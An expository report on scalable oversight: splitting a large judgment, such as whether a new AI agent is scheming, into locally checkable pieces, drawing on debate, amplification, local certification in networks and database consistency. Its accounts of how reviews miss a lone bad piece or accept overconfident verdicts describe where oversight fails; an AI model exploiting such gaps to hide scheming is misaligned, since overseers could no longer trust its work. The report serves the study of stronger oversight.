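# When a large oversight judgment can be split into locally checkable pieces

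## What it means to split a judgment and check the pieces

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. The work may be too long to read, such as the full record of a month of automated experiments, or too hard to follow, such as a short proof that uses unfamiliar concepts. In either case, an overseer who just looks over the output and gives an opinion will approve some bad work.

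*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a great deal depends on such an opinion. Developers may hand a growing share of safety research to AI agents, then use the results to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe to deploy. They would draw on a large body of papers and experiments to estimate the probability that the new agent is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Training the research agents to win human approval would concentrate their remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

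Several proposals split the large judgment into smaller questions. A person or a trusted model answers some or all of these separately, and a rule turns the answers into a verdict on the whole.

### Factored cognition, amplification and debate

*Factored Cognition*, which the research non-profit Ought presented in 2018, starts from a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts and weigh a few considerations but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person then gets 100 assistants, each a fast copy of the person with 15 minutes of their own, and each assistant gets 100 more. These two levels of delegation provide 10,101 quarter-hours, or more than 2,500 hours, although nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. Stated informally, the factored cognition hypothesis is that people can keep splitting any task until a single person can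 do each of the smallest parts. Ought left open which tasks, if any, could not be done this way. An exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook may be one, because a student who has worked through the earlier chapters has built up intuitions over weeks, and it is unclear how people with 15 minutes each could replace those intuitions.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns this kind of delegation into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert H receives a question, breaks it into subquestions and gives each one to a copy of the current AI model X. H then uses the copies' answers to answer the original question. X is trained to predict the answers that H and the copies produce together, and copies of the improved X then help H with further questions. At first X answers at random and H does all the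 work, but as X improves, H mostly coordinates. H never has to read a long document in full, because H can look at small parts of it and delegate questions about the rest. For a proposed transit system, the subquestions might concern its cost, its usefulness to different groups of riders and its possible problems, and each of these would have its own subquestions.

The method assumes that a human coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. A small gain is enough, because X can still learn from a team that is only 10% better. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times, with a hand-written program instead of a person supplying the splits. X learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. This is good evidence that the training loop can work when good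 splits are available, but the experiment did not test whether people can find them for messier questions.

Debate uses an opponent to choose what the judge looks at. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements to convince a human judge, who picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches, prices or the weather, because the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible points and counterpoints. If both agents are strong, and each would have steered towards any weakness it could see, the outcome of that path is evidence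 about the whole tree. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. With perfect play, debate can in principle settle a far larger class of problems than the judge could settle alone. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the accuracy of a classifier that saw only six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

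*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that debate resembles factored cognition, since a debate zooms in on a claim that is easy to verify and factored cognition ends in subtasks that a person can manage. But under amplification, at least at first, the human must think of useful subquestions without knowing the answer, while in a debate an agent that already knows the answer can choose the split that makes it easiest to check. For example, someone who knows the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers will ask whether every finite list of primes leaves out at least one prime, and the rest of the proof is short. Someone who doesn't know the proof may never think of that question. A debate can therefore use a good split that a person would be unable to find on their own.

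### The tree of questions

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines splitting precisely enough to support proofs. The definition was written for debate, but it describes the other two proposals equally well as long as the questions have yes-or-no answers.

A split replaces one question with *q* smaller questions, called **pieces**, and *q* is the **width** of the split. A **combining rule** takes the answers to the pieces and returns an answer to the original question. Examples are "all must be true" and "most must be true". Li and colleagues, who call the rule a one-step aggregator, require it to be simple and want all parties to agree on it before the debate begins. They also require it to return the correct answer to the original question whenever the answers to the pieces are correct. A split that meets this condition is an **exact split**. The condition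 does not apply when some of the answers are wrong. The rule may also reject a proposed split, so the parties can exclude splits whose validity a human could not easily confirm, though this also excludes some valid ones.

Each piece can be split in turn. The number of levels of splitting, *d*, is the **depth** of the tree, and the pieces that nobody splits further are its **leaves**. The **judge** decides the leaves directly. In the theory, the judge is an oracle that can answer any single question and whose answers count as correct by definition. A full tree of width *q* has *q*^*d* leaves, so a width of 99 and a depth of three give 970,299. Nobody has to write out such a tree in advance, because the debaters can produce the parts they need as they go. The practical hope is to reach a reliable verdict after the judge has seen only a few leaves.

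This report uses two examples throughout. The first is a calculation of 1,024 steps and the claim that every step follows correctly from the line before it. This claim splits naturally into two smaller ones, that steps 1 to 512 are all correct and that steps 513 to 1,024 are all correct. The combining rule is "all must be true". Ten rounds of halving lead to single steps, so the tree has width 2, depth 10 and 1,024 leaves. Irving and colleagues describe a debate of this shape about a long deterministic simulation. One agent states the result at the end and at the midpoint, and the other points to the half that contains a lie. They repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

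The other example comes from Li and colleagues, who imagine an AI agent defending a modelling assumption in social science research by claiming that most of 99 published papers support some finding. Each piece is the claim that one paper is correct and supports the finding, and the combining rule is that most pieces, here at least 50, must be true. If the judge can decide on each paper directly, the tree has width 99 and depth 1. Otherwise, each paper needs its own tree.

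A single bad step makes the claim about the calculation false, but the effect of a bad paper depends on how many papers support the finding. If 66 do, 16 of those could turn out to be worthless and the claim about the papers would still be true. If exactly 50 do, one worthless paper among them would make the claim false.

### When a split is exact

Whether a split is exact can depend on the wording of the question. Splitting the calculation in half is exact for the claim that every step is correct, but not for the claim that the final figure is right, because two errors may cancel out. The rule "all must be true" then returns "no" because one of the pieces is false, even though the figure is right. Similarly, correct answers about all 99 papers establish whether most of them support the finding, but not whether the finding is true, unless one has already agreed to believe whatever most of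 the correct papers support.

One way to secure the step from the pieces to the whole is a fixed combining rule, and another is to make the step itself a piece. In the second approach, an explanation of a statement *s* consists of supporting statements plus the statement that they together imply *s*. Anyone who rejects *s* must reject at least one of these. If the supporting statements are all true but irrelevant, the implication is false, and a critic can attack it or ask for an explanation of it, like any other statement. The claim about the papers also fits this form, with 50 statements about individual papers plus the implication that 50 out of 99 is most. But one mistaken statement then breaks the explanation, even when plenty of other papers could have been used instead.

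This account also makes the factored cognition hypothesis more precise. Level 0 contains every statement the judge can verify directly. Level 1 adds the statements that have an explanation made up entirely of level-0 statements, including the statement that the explanation implies the conclusion. Higher levels are defined in the same way. In an idealised debate, one agent gives explanations, the other picks the item to question next, and both are as capable as the game allows. The agent defending a true answer can be sure of ending on something the judge can verify if and only if that answer appears at some level. For debate, the hypothesis is therefore that the true answer to every question of interest appears at some level. This is not guaranteed to hold for questions that depend on taste, long experience or a feel for a subject.

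The account leaves out the context a judge needs to check each piece. A judge cannot check a line in a proof such as "now divide both sides by *y*" without knowing what *y* is. Pieces are rarely self-contained as written, so whoever splits the judgment has to supply the necessary definitions without including the whole problem.

### Completeness and soundness

Exactness is a property of a split. The procedure that uses the split must also be complete and sound, two terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. **Completeness** means that the procedure accepts a correct claim when someone defends it honestly. **Soundness** means that it rejects a false claim however cleverly someone defends it. A judge can trivially achieve soundness alone by rejecting every claim, or completeness alone by accepting every claim.

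In practice, soundness and completeness hold only up to some probability. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call a review certified if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true one, honestly defended, with probability at least 1 − γ, where the designer chooses the error levels δ and γ. An exact split does not by itself guarantee that a review meets these bounds. Suppose a reviewer picks one of the 1,024 steps at random, checks it without error and accepts the calculation if that step is correct. Completeness is perfect because a correct calculation always passes, but a calculation with one bad step also passes 1,023 times out of 1,024.

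### Three ways a split can fail

**Judging every piece correctly may not settle the whole judgment.** Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten papers mislead together about once in ten million cases. If the whole 20% comes from one assumption that the papers share, they all mislead together one time in five. A reviewer could find each paper sound, within its stated uncertainty, and still reach a badly overconfident verdict. Checking each paper more carefully does not help. The reviewer needs either a different split, with the shared assumption as its own piece, or a combining rule that accounts for the dependence. Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory rule of this kind.

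**Nobody may find the bad piece.** Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The schedule must meet *J* requirements about speakers and rooms, and the organiser checks one at random. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*. With 500 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser will usually miss it, even though the split is exact and the organiser has made no mistake. More random checks would help, as would an opponent who knows where to look, or an argument built so that a false conclusion requires many false pieces.

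**The judge may err on a piece.** The organiser might draw the right requirement but misread the room number. Zhang and colleagues bound this kind of error separately from the chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim, because a better way of choosing checks doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying them out. Some pieces are also hard to judge. Assessing the safety of a new agent, for example, requires deciding how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about such questions. Splitting is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far that holds for alignment research. The remedies are easier pieces, better-trained judges and repeated judgments, though repetition helps only to the extent that the judges don't share blind spots.

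Fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but there are more of them to search, and each includes less of the context showing how it fits with the rest. Extra checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also make a true claim more likely to be rejected if the judge is fallible and one failed check is enough for rejection.

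## Which properties can be verified by checkers that see only their surroundings

Computer scientists have studied a simplified version of this problem since about 1990. Faults in a large network can corrupt the data on any machine, so the network needs a way to detect errors with little overhead. No machine can inspect the whole network, so each one checks itself and its immediate neighbours and raises an alarm if it finds an error. A single alarm is enough to start a repair.

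*Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) surveys the theory that grew out of this practice. A network consists of *n* nodes joined by edges. It is connected, meaning that a chain of edges links any two nodes, and each node has its own name. Every node runs the same program, which reads everything within a fixed distance and outputs "accept" or "reject". The network passes only if every node accepts. This splits the question about the network into *n* pieces, one per node, with the combining rule "all must be true".

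The theory assumes that the program never makes a mistake and can do unlimited computation on what it sees. No human or AI judge is like that, but the assumption makes the negative results stronger. If the nodes cannot verify a property, it is because they lack information, so a cleverer judge with the same view would fail too.

### Properties that need no help

Suppose each node has a colour, and the claim is that no two neighbours have the same one. Each node compares its colour with its neighbours' colours, and if two neighbours match, both reject. The 1,024-step calculation is similar, because each checker needs only one step and the line before it. In the 1990s, Naor and Stockmeyer defined the class of problems whose solutions nodes can check in this way, and called these problems locally checkable labellings.

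Some properties that seem to depend on the whole network can be checked locally. One example is whether a walk can cross every edge exactly once and return to its start. Göös and Suomela (2011), in *Locally Checkable Proofs*, point out that each node only has to count its own edges, because such a walk exists if and only if every count is even.

Other properties sound simple but cannot be checked locally, such as whether a connected network is a path, meaning a line of nodes with two ends. Cycles are easy to recognise, because a connected network is a cycle exactly when every node has two neighbours. A path differs from a cycle by a single edge, yet no local program can accept all paths and reject all cycles. Removing one edge from a cycle of 1,000 nodes gives a path, and removing an edge on the far side instead gives a second path. A correct program makes every node accept in both paths.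 But each node of the cycle is far from at least one of the two cuts, so its surroundings in the cycle are identical to its surroundings in one of the paths. Every node therefore accepts the cycle too. The same would happen if nodes could see ten steps instead of one.

The rule "all must be true" also treats a property and its opposite differently. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud (2016) note in *Survey of Distributed Decision* that nodes can check that a colouring has no clashes, but cannot in general check that it has one, because every node would have to accept on the basis of a clash that might be on the other side of the network. Requiring a majority of nodes to reject a bad network, instead of just one, has the same problem, since most nodes are far from the fault.

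### Certificates, and a spanning tree worked through

A **certificate** is a note that a prover attaches to a node. The prover sees the entire network and tries to make every node accept, whether or not the claim is true. Each node reads its own certificate and those of its neighbours. Completeness and soundness hold with certainty. If the property holds, some set of certificates makes every node accept, and if it does not, at least one node rejects, whatever the prover writes.

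Korman, Kutten and Peleg introduced this arrangement and called it a proof-labelling scheme. In their version, a node sees only its neighbours' certificates. Göös and Suomela's locally checkable proofs let a node see everything within a fixed distance, including the other nodes' names. Most properties need certificates of about the same length in both versions.

A short note at each node lets the nodes check that they form a path rather than a cycle. The prover numbers the nodes by their distance from one end. A node with the number 0 checks that it has only one neighbour. A node with a larger number *d* checks that one neighbour has *d* − 1 and that the other, if there is one, has *d* + 1. No numbering passes on a cycle, because a node with the smallest number either has 0 and two neighbours, or has a larger number and no neighbour with a smaller one.

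The most useful example is the spanning tree, a set of edges that links all the nodes without forming a loop. Suppose someone marks some edges and claims they form a spanning tree. No node can confirm this from its surroundings alone, because a loop may be too long for it to see, or the marked edges may form two separate trees in different parts of the network.

The prover chooses a node as the root and gives every node two items, the name of the root and the node's own distance from it along the marked edges. Each node then checks three things:

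- All its neighbours, including those across unmarked edges, have the same root name as it does.
- If its distance is 0, its own name is the root name, and every neighbour across a marked edge has distance 1.
- If its distance is *d* > 0, exactly one neighbour across a marked edge has distance *d* − 1, and all the others have *d* + 1.

With a real spanning tree and an honest prover, every node accepts. With anything else, forgery fails for one of two reasons.

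If the marked edges contain a loop, a node with the largest distance on the loop, *d*, rejects, whatever distances the prover has written. Neither of its neighbours on the loop has a larger number, so both would need *d* − 1 to satisfy the third check, which allows only one such neighbour. If *d* is 0, the node rejects because its neighbours should have 1. For example, if the prover writes 3, 4, 5 and 4 around a loop of four nodes, the node with 5 rejects because it sees two neighbours with 4. The node with 3 may accept, because it could have a neighbour with 2 outside the loop.

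If there is no loop but the marked edges form several separate trees, the node with the smallest distance in each tree has no neighbour one step closer to the root, so it will reject unless its distance is 0. Each tree must therefore contain a node with distance 0, and each of those nodes must have its own name as the root name. Because these names differ, the root name changes between neighbouring nodes somewhere on any route between two such nodes, and the nodes on either side of the change reject.

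Each certificate contains two numbers. In a network of a million nodes, named 1 to 1,000,000, each number takes 20 bits, so 40 bits per node are enough to verify a property of the whole network.

Nodes can also use a spanning tree to count. The prover gives each node a total for the part of the tree that starts at that node. The node checks that its total equals the sum of the totals of the nodes just below it, plus one if the node itself counts. The same idea works for the claim that most of 99 papers support a finding. The papers go in a fixed order, and each one carries a running total of supporting papers so far. The reviewer of paper 37 checks that its total equals the one on paper 36, plus one if paper 37 supports the finding. The last reviewer also checks that the final total is at least 50. No reviewer reads more than one paper and two short numbers, and if any total is false, at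 least one reviewer's check will fail.

This turns a "most must be true" rule into an "all must be true" rule, so a single mistake can cause a rejection. If 66 papers support the finding and one reviewer wrongly decides that paper 37 does not, the total will not match and the reviewer will reject, even though that mistake would not have changed the result under the original rule.

### How long the certificates must be

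The table gives the certificate size per node for several claims, taken from the surveys by Feuilloley and by Göös and Suomela. "Order log *n*" means the size grows in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, which is roughly the number of digits in *n*.

| Claim about a network of *n* nodes | Bits per node |
|---|---|
| The colours already on the nodes do not clash | 0 |
| *k* colours are enough to colour the network without a clash | at most order log *k* |
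| The marked edges form a spanning tree | order log *n* |
| No two nodes are more than *k* steps apart | at least order *n*/*k*, at most order *n* log *n* |
| Three colours are not enough | at least order *n*²/log *n*, at most order *n*² |
| The network is symmetric | order *n*² |
| Any computable property of the network's shape | at most order *n*² |

A network is symmetric if some or all of its nodes can trade places so that all neighbours remain neighbours.

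The last row of the table follows from a brute-force method. The prover gives every node a complete map of the network. Neighbours check that their maps are identical, and each node checks that the map shows its own edges correctly, then works out the answer from it. This hardly splits the judgment, since every node answers the original question in full.

The prover can show that three colours are enough by writing a colour on each node, which takes two bits. In 2022 it was still unknown whether *k* colours could be certified with fewer than order log *k* bits. That year, Ardévol Martínez, Caoduro and colleagues proved in *Lower bound for constant-size local certification* that one bit is too few for three or more colours, at least when nodes cannot see their neighbours' names. They also observed that all the natural properties studied so far need certificates whose size is constant, grows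 with a power of log *n*, or grows with a power of *n*.

A proof that three colours are *not* enough must be almost as long as a description of the full map, because it has to rule out every possible three-colouring.

Some claims that something doesn't exist take much less information to verify. One example is the claim that no assignment of workers to jobs fills more jobs than a given one. In a network with an edge between each worker and every job they can do, the prover marks some workers and jobs so that every edge has at least one marked end. If the marks fall on exactly one member of each assigned pair and on nothing else, no larger assignment exists, because every pair in any assignment contains a marked member that no other pair shares. The nodes can check both conditions locally, with one bit each to record whether they are marked.

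Certifying a looser property can also take far fewer bits. Certifying that no two nodes are more than *k* steps apart takes at least order *n*/*k* bits. If the nodes must accept when the largest distance is at most *k* and reject when it is at least 2*k*, and may do either in between, order log *n* bits are enough.

### Why shorter certificates fail

The lower bounds come from splicing, which means cutting up networks that every node accepts and joining the parts into a network for which the claim is false, without changing any node's local view.

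Suppose a scheme certifies paths with only four bits per node, and nodes see their neighbours' certificates but not their names. Four bits allow 16 certificates, so two adjacent nodes can have 256 ordered pairs of certificates. A path of 1,000 nodes has 999 adjacent pairs, so at least one pair of certificates, say *x* followed by *y*, occurs four or more times. Cutting the path between *x* and *y* at the first and last occurrences, discarding the outer parts, and joining the ends of the middle part produces a cycle. The left end of the middle part has certificate *y* and lost a neighbour with *x*, but its new neighbour, the right end, also has *x*. Likewise, the right end still has a neighbour with *y*. Every node therefore sees the same certificates as before, so the scheme accepts the cycle.

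To prevent such repeats, the certificates must grow in proportion to log *n*. Göös and Suomela extend the bound to nodes that can see names by gluing several short cycles into a long one. The same construction proves the bound for the claim that a network has exactly one leader, since each short cycle has one leader and the long one has several.

The bound for symmetry uses a bigger splice. Take a network with no symmetry, make a copy, and connect the two by a long path. The result is symmetric because the halves can swap places. If two different starting networks led to the same certificates on a short stretch of the path, one could attach the left half of the first to the right half of the second. Each node would still see something it had accepted before, although the halves no longer match. So the certificates on that stretch must be different for every possible starting network. There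 are so many of these networks that naming one takes order *n*² bits, and all those bits have to fit on a handful of nodes. For the claim that three colours are not enough, the certificates on order log *n* nodes must hold about as much information, so the bound is divided by log *n*.

*Redundancy in Distributed Proofs* (Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and colleagues, 2018) shows that on any network without loops, letting nodes see *t* steps instead of one shortens the certificates by a factor of about *t*. On a path, the prover can keep two adjacent certificates out of every *t*, drop the rest, and spread the contents of those it keeps evenly over the nodes. The nodes in each gap then try every way of filling it and accept if one works. But each node now reads about *t* times as many certificates, each about 1/*t* as long, so the total amount it reads hardly changes.

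### What certificate length means for a review

Feuilloley suggests using certificate size to measure how local a property is. In a review, the certificates are notes given to each judge, and their size estimates how much each judge must know about the rest of the work. Judges need no notes to check that each line of a calculation follows from the previous one. To check a count, they need a short running total. If the notes for a claim would be nearly as long as the work itself, splitting the claim among judges who each see one part saves very little.

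The theory takes the network as given, but a reviewer can choose how to arrange the pieces. Suppose the reviewer of the 99 papers also wants to know that no two of them use the same dataset, because shared data could make them all wrong together. With the papers in an arbitrary order, this is a global claim. Certifying that all nodes hold different values takes certificates that grow with a power of *n*, since a note in the middle has to record which values have already appeared. But if someone sorts the papers alphabetically by dataset, each judge can do without notes and only has to check that the next name comes strictly later in the alphabet.

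Certificate size also requires an exact definition of the property. Nobody has defined "this agent is not scheming" as a property of a collection of papers and experiments, so the claim has no certificate size, although some of its supporting claims may have one.

### Asking a random question after the prover has committed

The sizes in the table apply to a prover who writes the certificates and then leaves. Kol, Oshman and Saxena (2018), in *Interactive Distributed Proofs*, let the nodes reply with random numbers and get further answers. For symmetry, this reduces the communication per node from order *n*² bits to order log *n*. Their protocol has three messages:

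1. The prover tells each node which node it trades places with under the supposed symmetry. The prover also supplies a spanning tree, with certificates, whose root is a node that moves.
2. Each node sends back a random number. The root's number selects a hash function, which is a rule that turns a long list into a short number so that two different lists rarely give the same result.
3. The prover repeats the root's choice to everyone and gives each node two subtotals. One is the hash of the edges in the part of the tree below that node, and the other is the hash of the same edges after the rearrangement. Each node checks the subtotals against its own edges and the subtotals of the nodes just below it. The root checks that the two final totals are equal.

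The hash is linear, meaning that the hash of a sum is the sum of the hashes, so the nodes can add it up piece by piece without any node seeing the whole list of edges. If the rearrangement is not a symmetry, the lists before and after it differ, and with the hash functions that Kol and colleagues use, the totals match with probability at most 1/(10*n*), where *n* is the number of nodes. For 1,000 nodes, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

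The order of the messages is essential because a prover that knew the hash function first could search for a false rearrangement that happened to give equal totals. When the random numbers come first, Kol and colleagues use a much longer hash, which makes such a rearrangement unlikely to exist but raises the amount of communication to order *n* log *n*. A protocol with less communication may be possible, since the best lower bound that *Distributed Quantum Interactive Proofs* (2022) reports for this order of messages is only log *n*.

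Symmetry is one of many properties that the nodes can check with short messages. *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (Naor, Parter and Yogev, 2018) shows that the nodes can do any check in three messages of order log *n* bits each if one computer that sees the whole network could do it in time proportional to *n*. This includes checking whether a sparse network can be drawn on paper with no edges crossing.

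Adding an opponent can also reduce the size of the certificates. Naor and colleagues describe an earlier system by Feuilloley, Fraigniaud and Hirvonen in which a prover and a disprover take turns writing certificates. Two rounds are enough to verify symmetry with certificates of order log *n* bits and no randomness. This is close to debate as Irving and colleagues propose it, except that a network of limited checkers replaces the single judge.

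Overseers can easily apply the lesson about ordering by requiring an AI system to state all its intermediate claims before anyone decides which to examine. The tiny error probability is harder to reproduce because it relies on a hash that exposes any difference between two lists, however small. Ordinary prose has no such hash, though probabilistically checkable proofs achieve something similar by rewriting the argument.

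Randomness helps less without a prover. Suppose the claim is that at most one node has a mark. Unmarked nodes always accept, and each marked node accepts with probability *p*. A network with one mark passes with probability *p*, and a network with two or more fails with probability at least 1 − *p*². Setting *p* to about 0.618 makes both probabilities about 62%. Normally, one would repeat such a test many times and take the majority result. Feuilloley and Fraigniaud explain that the nodes cannot do this because each has access only to its own outputs and a different node may reject each time. A supervisor who collects every output can count the rounds in which at least one node rejected, so this weakness need not affect a review with a central organiser.

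### Computing one part of a global solution

Sometimes an overseer needs only one part of a large answer but wants it to be consistent with the parts nobody has asked for. Rubinfeld, Tamir, Vardi and Xie studied this problem in *Fast Local Computation Algorithms* (2011). A local computation algorithm computes any requested part of a solution from a small portion of the input, and its answers all belong to the same global solution.

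A simple algorithm can choose a set of nodes in which no two are neighbours and to which no further node can be added. It gives every node a random rank, and a node belongs to the set if none of its lower-ranked neighbours does. To decide whether a node belongs, the algorithm checks those neighbours, then their lower-ranked neighbours, and so on. When each node has only a few neighbours, these chains tend to end quickly. Queries about different nodes get compatible answers because they use the same ranks.

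A solution that is easy to check locally can still be hard to compute locally. For example, checkers can verify a two-colouring of a path by comparing each node with its neighbours. But the colour of one node determines the colour of every other, so an algorithm that sees only a small part of a long path cannot consistently colour nodes that are far apart.

### When only one node objects

Soundness guarantees only that at least one node will object, even if most of the network is wrong. That is enough if every node reports, but an overseer who samples a few nodes at random will probably miss a lone objection, just as they would probably miss the single bad step in the calculation.

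Feuilloley and Fraigniaud (2017) therefore define a stronger requirement in *Error-Sensitive Proof-Labeling Schemes*. Let *d* be the smallest number of nodes whose data would have to change to make the claim true. A scheme is error-sensitive if, for some constant α > 0, at least α*d* nodes reject whatever certificates they are given. If α is 1 and a tenth of the nodes need to change, random sampling will find a rejecting node after about ten checks on average. This makes widespread errors easy to detect, but if a single bad node makes the claim false, as few as one node may reject.

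Some properties have no error-sensitive scheme, and whether one exists can depend on the format of the data. Spanning trees have one if each node stores a list of its neighbours in the tree, but not if it stores a pointer to the next node on the way to the root. Suppose the left half of the nodes on a long path point left, towards a root at the left end, and the right half point right, towards a root at the right end. With suitable certificates, only the nodes in the middle detect a problem, yet half of the pointers would have to change to leave a single root. If the nodes store lists instead, equally few nodes object, but the only error is a missing edge in the middle, which can be repaired by correcting two lists.

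A node may also reject because of bad data at a distant node, since certificates make distant errors detectable. Similarly, a judge who finds that two notes disagree has shown that something is wrong, but not necessarily where.

### Corrupted certificates

In the standard theory, certificates may be dishonest when the claim is false, but when it is true, the nodes receive exactly what the honest prover wrote. In *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026), an adversary may alter up to *i* of the honest prover's certificates within 2*i* + 1 steps of any node. The nodes themselves still work correctly. This threatens completeness, because one altered certificate can cause a node to reject a true claim.

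The solution lets each node see up to 2*i* + 1 steps away. The node tries every way of changing up to *i* certificates within that range and accepts if one of them would satisfy all the nodes within 2*i* steps.

This tolerance could let a false claim through if neighbouring nodes accepted because of incompatible repairs. Garncarek and colleagues rule this out by proving that any two neighbours must agree on the repaired certificates for both of them. The proof depends on the property, and they give it for three properties: that a network contains a cycle, that it contains none, and that two colours are enough to colour it. For the first property, they also show that a view of *i* steps is too short, even if the adversary alters only *i* certificates in the whole network. So with one altered certificate, a view of three steps is enough but a view of one step is not.

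## When pieces that agree with one another form a consistent whole

Let A, B and C each be "yes" or "no", and consider three claims: A differs from B, B differs from C, and C differs from A. Any two of these claims can hold together, but not all three, because at least two of A, B and C must match. *Contextuality beyond the Kochen-Specker theorem* (2016) reproduces a parable by the mathematician Ernst Specker in which a seer asks each of his daughter's suitors to predict which of three boxes contain a gem. The suitor must then open two boxes that he predicted to be both full or both empty. Every suitor finds exactly one gem and so fails. Nobody can open all three boxes at once, so nobody sees that the results for the three pairs could not all hold together.

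The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose one reviewer finds that A and B always differ, with a 50% chance of each arrangement, and two others find the same for B and C and for C and A. Their findings agree wherever they overlap, since A, B and C are each "yes" half the time. But no joint distribution fits all three findings. At most two of the three pairs can differ in any one outcome, so the three probabilities of differing can total at most 200%. Here they total 300%, and even a 70% chance of differing for each pair would exceed the limit.

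### When agreement in pairs is enough

Each piece can be written as a table whose columns are the unknowns it involves and whose rows are the combinations of values it allows. Two pieces agree if their tables allow the same combinations for the unknowns they share. The pieces form a consistent whole if a single table over all the unknowns gives each piece's table when the columns that piece lacks are deleted. Every row of that large table is an overall answer that fits all the pieces. If the pieces use probabilities, each row also has a probability, and deleting a column means adding the probabilities of rows that become identical.

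Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, found the condition under which probability distributions that agree where they overlap always form a consistent whole. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis (1983), in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, found a condition for database tables, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, prove that the two conditions are the same. Agreement between every pair of tables ensures a consistent whole, whatever the tables contain, exactly when their overlaps are **acyclic**.

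This depends only on which unknowns each piece involves, so an overseer can test for it before anyone has judged a piece. The test repeats two deletions:

- Delete any unknown that only one piece involves.
- Delete any piece whose remaining unknowns all appear in another piece.

The overlaps are acyclic if and only if these deletions eventually remove everything. This happens for a chain of pieces involving A and B, B and C, and C and D, but nothing can be deleted from the triangle, because every unknown is in two pieces and no piece contains another.

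Pieces that overlap in a cycle can be consistent, as with the claims that A equals B, B equals C and C equals A. But for every cyclic pattern, some set of tables agrees in pairs and has no consistent whole. Comparing larger groups of pieces may not help either. If 99 neighbouring pairs in a ring of 100 unknowns are claimed to be equal and the last pair is claimed to differ, any 99 of these claims can hold together, but all 100 cannot.

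### Building the whole one piece at a time

Acyclic overlaps always have a **join tree**, which links the pieces in a tree so that the pieces involving any given unknown form a connected part of it. For the chain above, the join tree is the chain itself. The triangle has no join tree because one of its pieces would have to sit between the other two. If that piece involves B and C, the pieces on either side both involve A but the middle one doesn't, so the pieces involving A are not connected.

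One can build the whole from a join tree by starting with any piece and adding the others one by one, moving outwards along the links. Any unknowns that a new piece shares with the pieces already in place also appear in the one it is linked to. Because the new piece agrees with that neighbour, it agrees with everything built so far. One can then extend each row of the growing table with every row of the new piece that has the same shared values.

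For probabilities, the rule is to multiply the probability of a row in the growing table by that of the matching row in the new piece, then divide by the probability of the values they share. Suppose B is "yes" with probability 50%, A and B are both "yes" with probability 30%, and B and C are both "yes" with probability 40%. The rule gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 24%, that all three are "yes".

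No piece covers A and C together, so other wholes fit the same figures, and the true probability could be anything from 20% to 30%. The rule treats A and C as independent once B is known. *Markov Measures and Markov Extensions* (Vorob'ev, 1963) proved that when the overlaps are acyclic, exactly one whole keeps this kind of independence throughout, but that whole may still be wrong. In Bowkis and colleagues' example of ten papers that share an assumption, this rule would give an overconfident verdict unless every paper's table includes the assumption as an unknown.

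Rounding can also break the guarantee. *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2023) shows that exact counts behave like probabilities, but counts recorded only as "none", "one" or "two or more" do not. With these rounded counts, even three pieces in a chain can agree in pairs without forming a consistent whole.

### Merging pieces when the overlaps are cyclic

If the overlaps are cyclic, a reviewer can merge pieces until a join tree exists. For the triangle, this means giving all three claims to one judge, who will see the contradiction. A longer ring can be covered by several small merged pieces. If six unknowns, A to F, form a ring, four pieces are enough: ABC, ACD, ADE and AEF. The judge of ABC works out what the claims about A and B and about B and C imply for A and C, and passes the result to the judge of ACD. The judges of ACD and ADE do the same in turn, and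 the judge of AEF can then tell whether the whole ring is consistent.

The same approach works for any pattern of overlaps. Atserias and Kolaitis explain that overlaps are acyclic exactly when they meet two conditions. First, every ring of four or more unknowns must have a shortcut, which is a piece containing two unknowns that aren't neighbours on the ring. Second, if every two unknowns in a group share a piece, some single piece must contain the whole group. A reviewer can therefore add shortcuts across the rings, then merge pieces wherever no single piece contains such a group.

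The work of checking depends on the size of the merged pieces. A piece with *w* yes-or-no unknowns has 2^*w* possible combinations, which is 8 for three unknowns, 1,024 for ten and over a million for 20. The **treewidth** of the overlaps is one less than the number of unknowns in the largest merged piece, when the merging keeps that piece as small as possible. A ring has treewidth 2 however long it is, so even a ring of 1,000 unknowns takes little work to check. A square grid of 400 unknowns, with a piece for every pair of neighbours, has treewidth 20, so at least one merged piece has at least 21 unknowns and over two million combinations. A judge may find a way to avoid checking every combination, but this isn't guaranteed.

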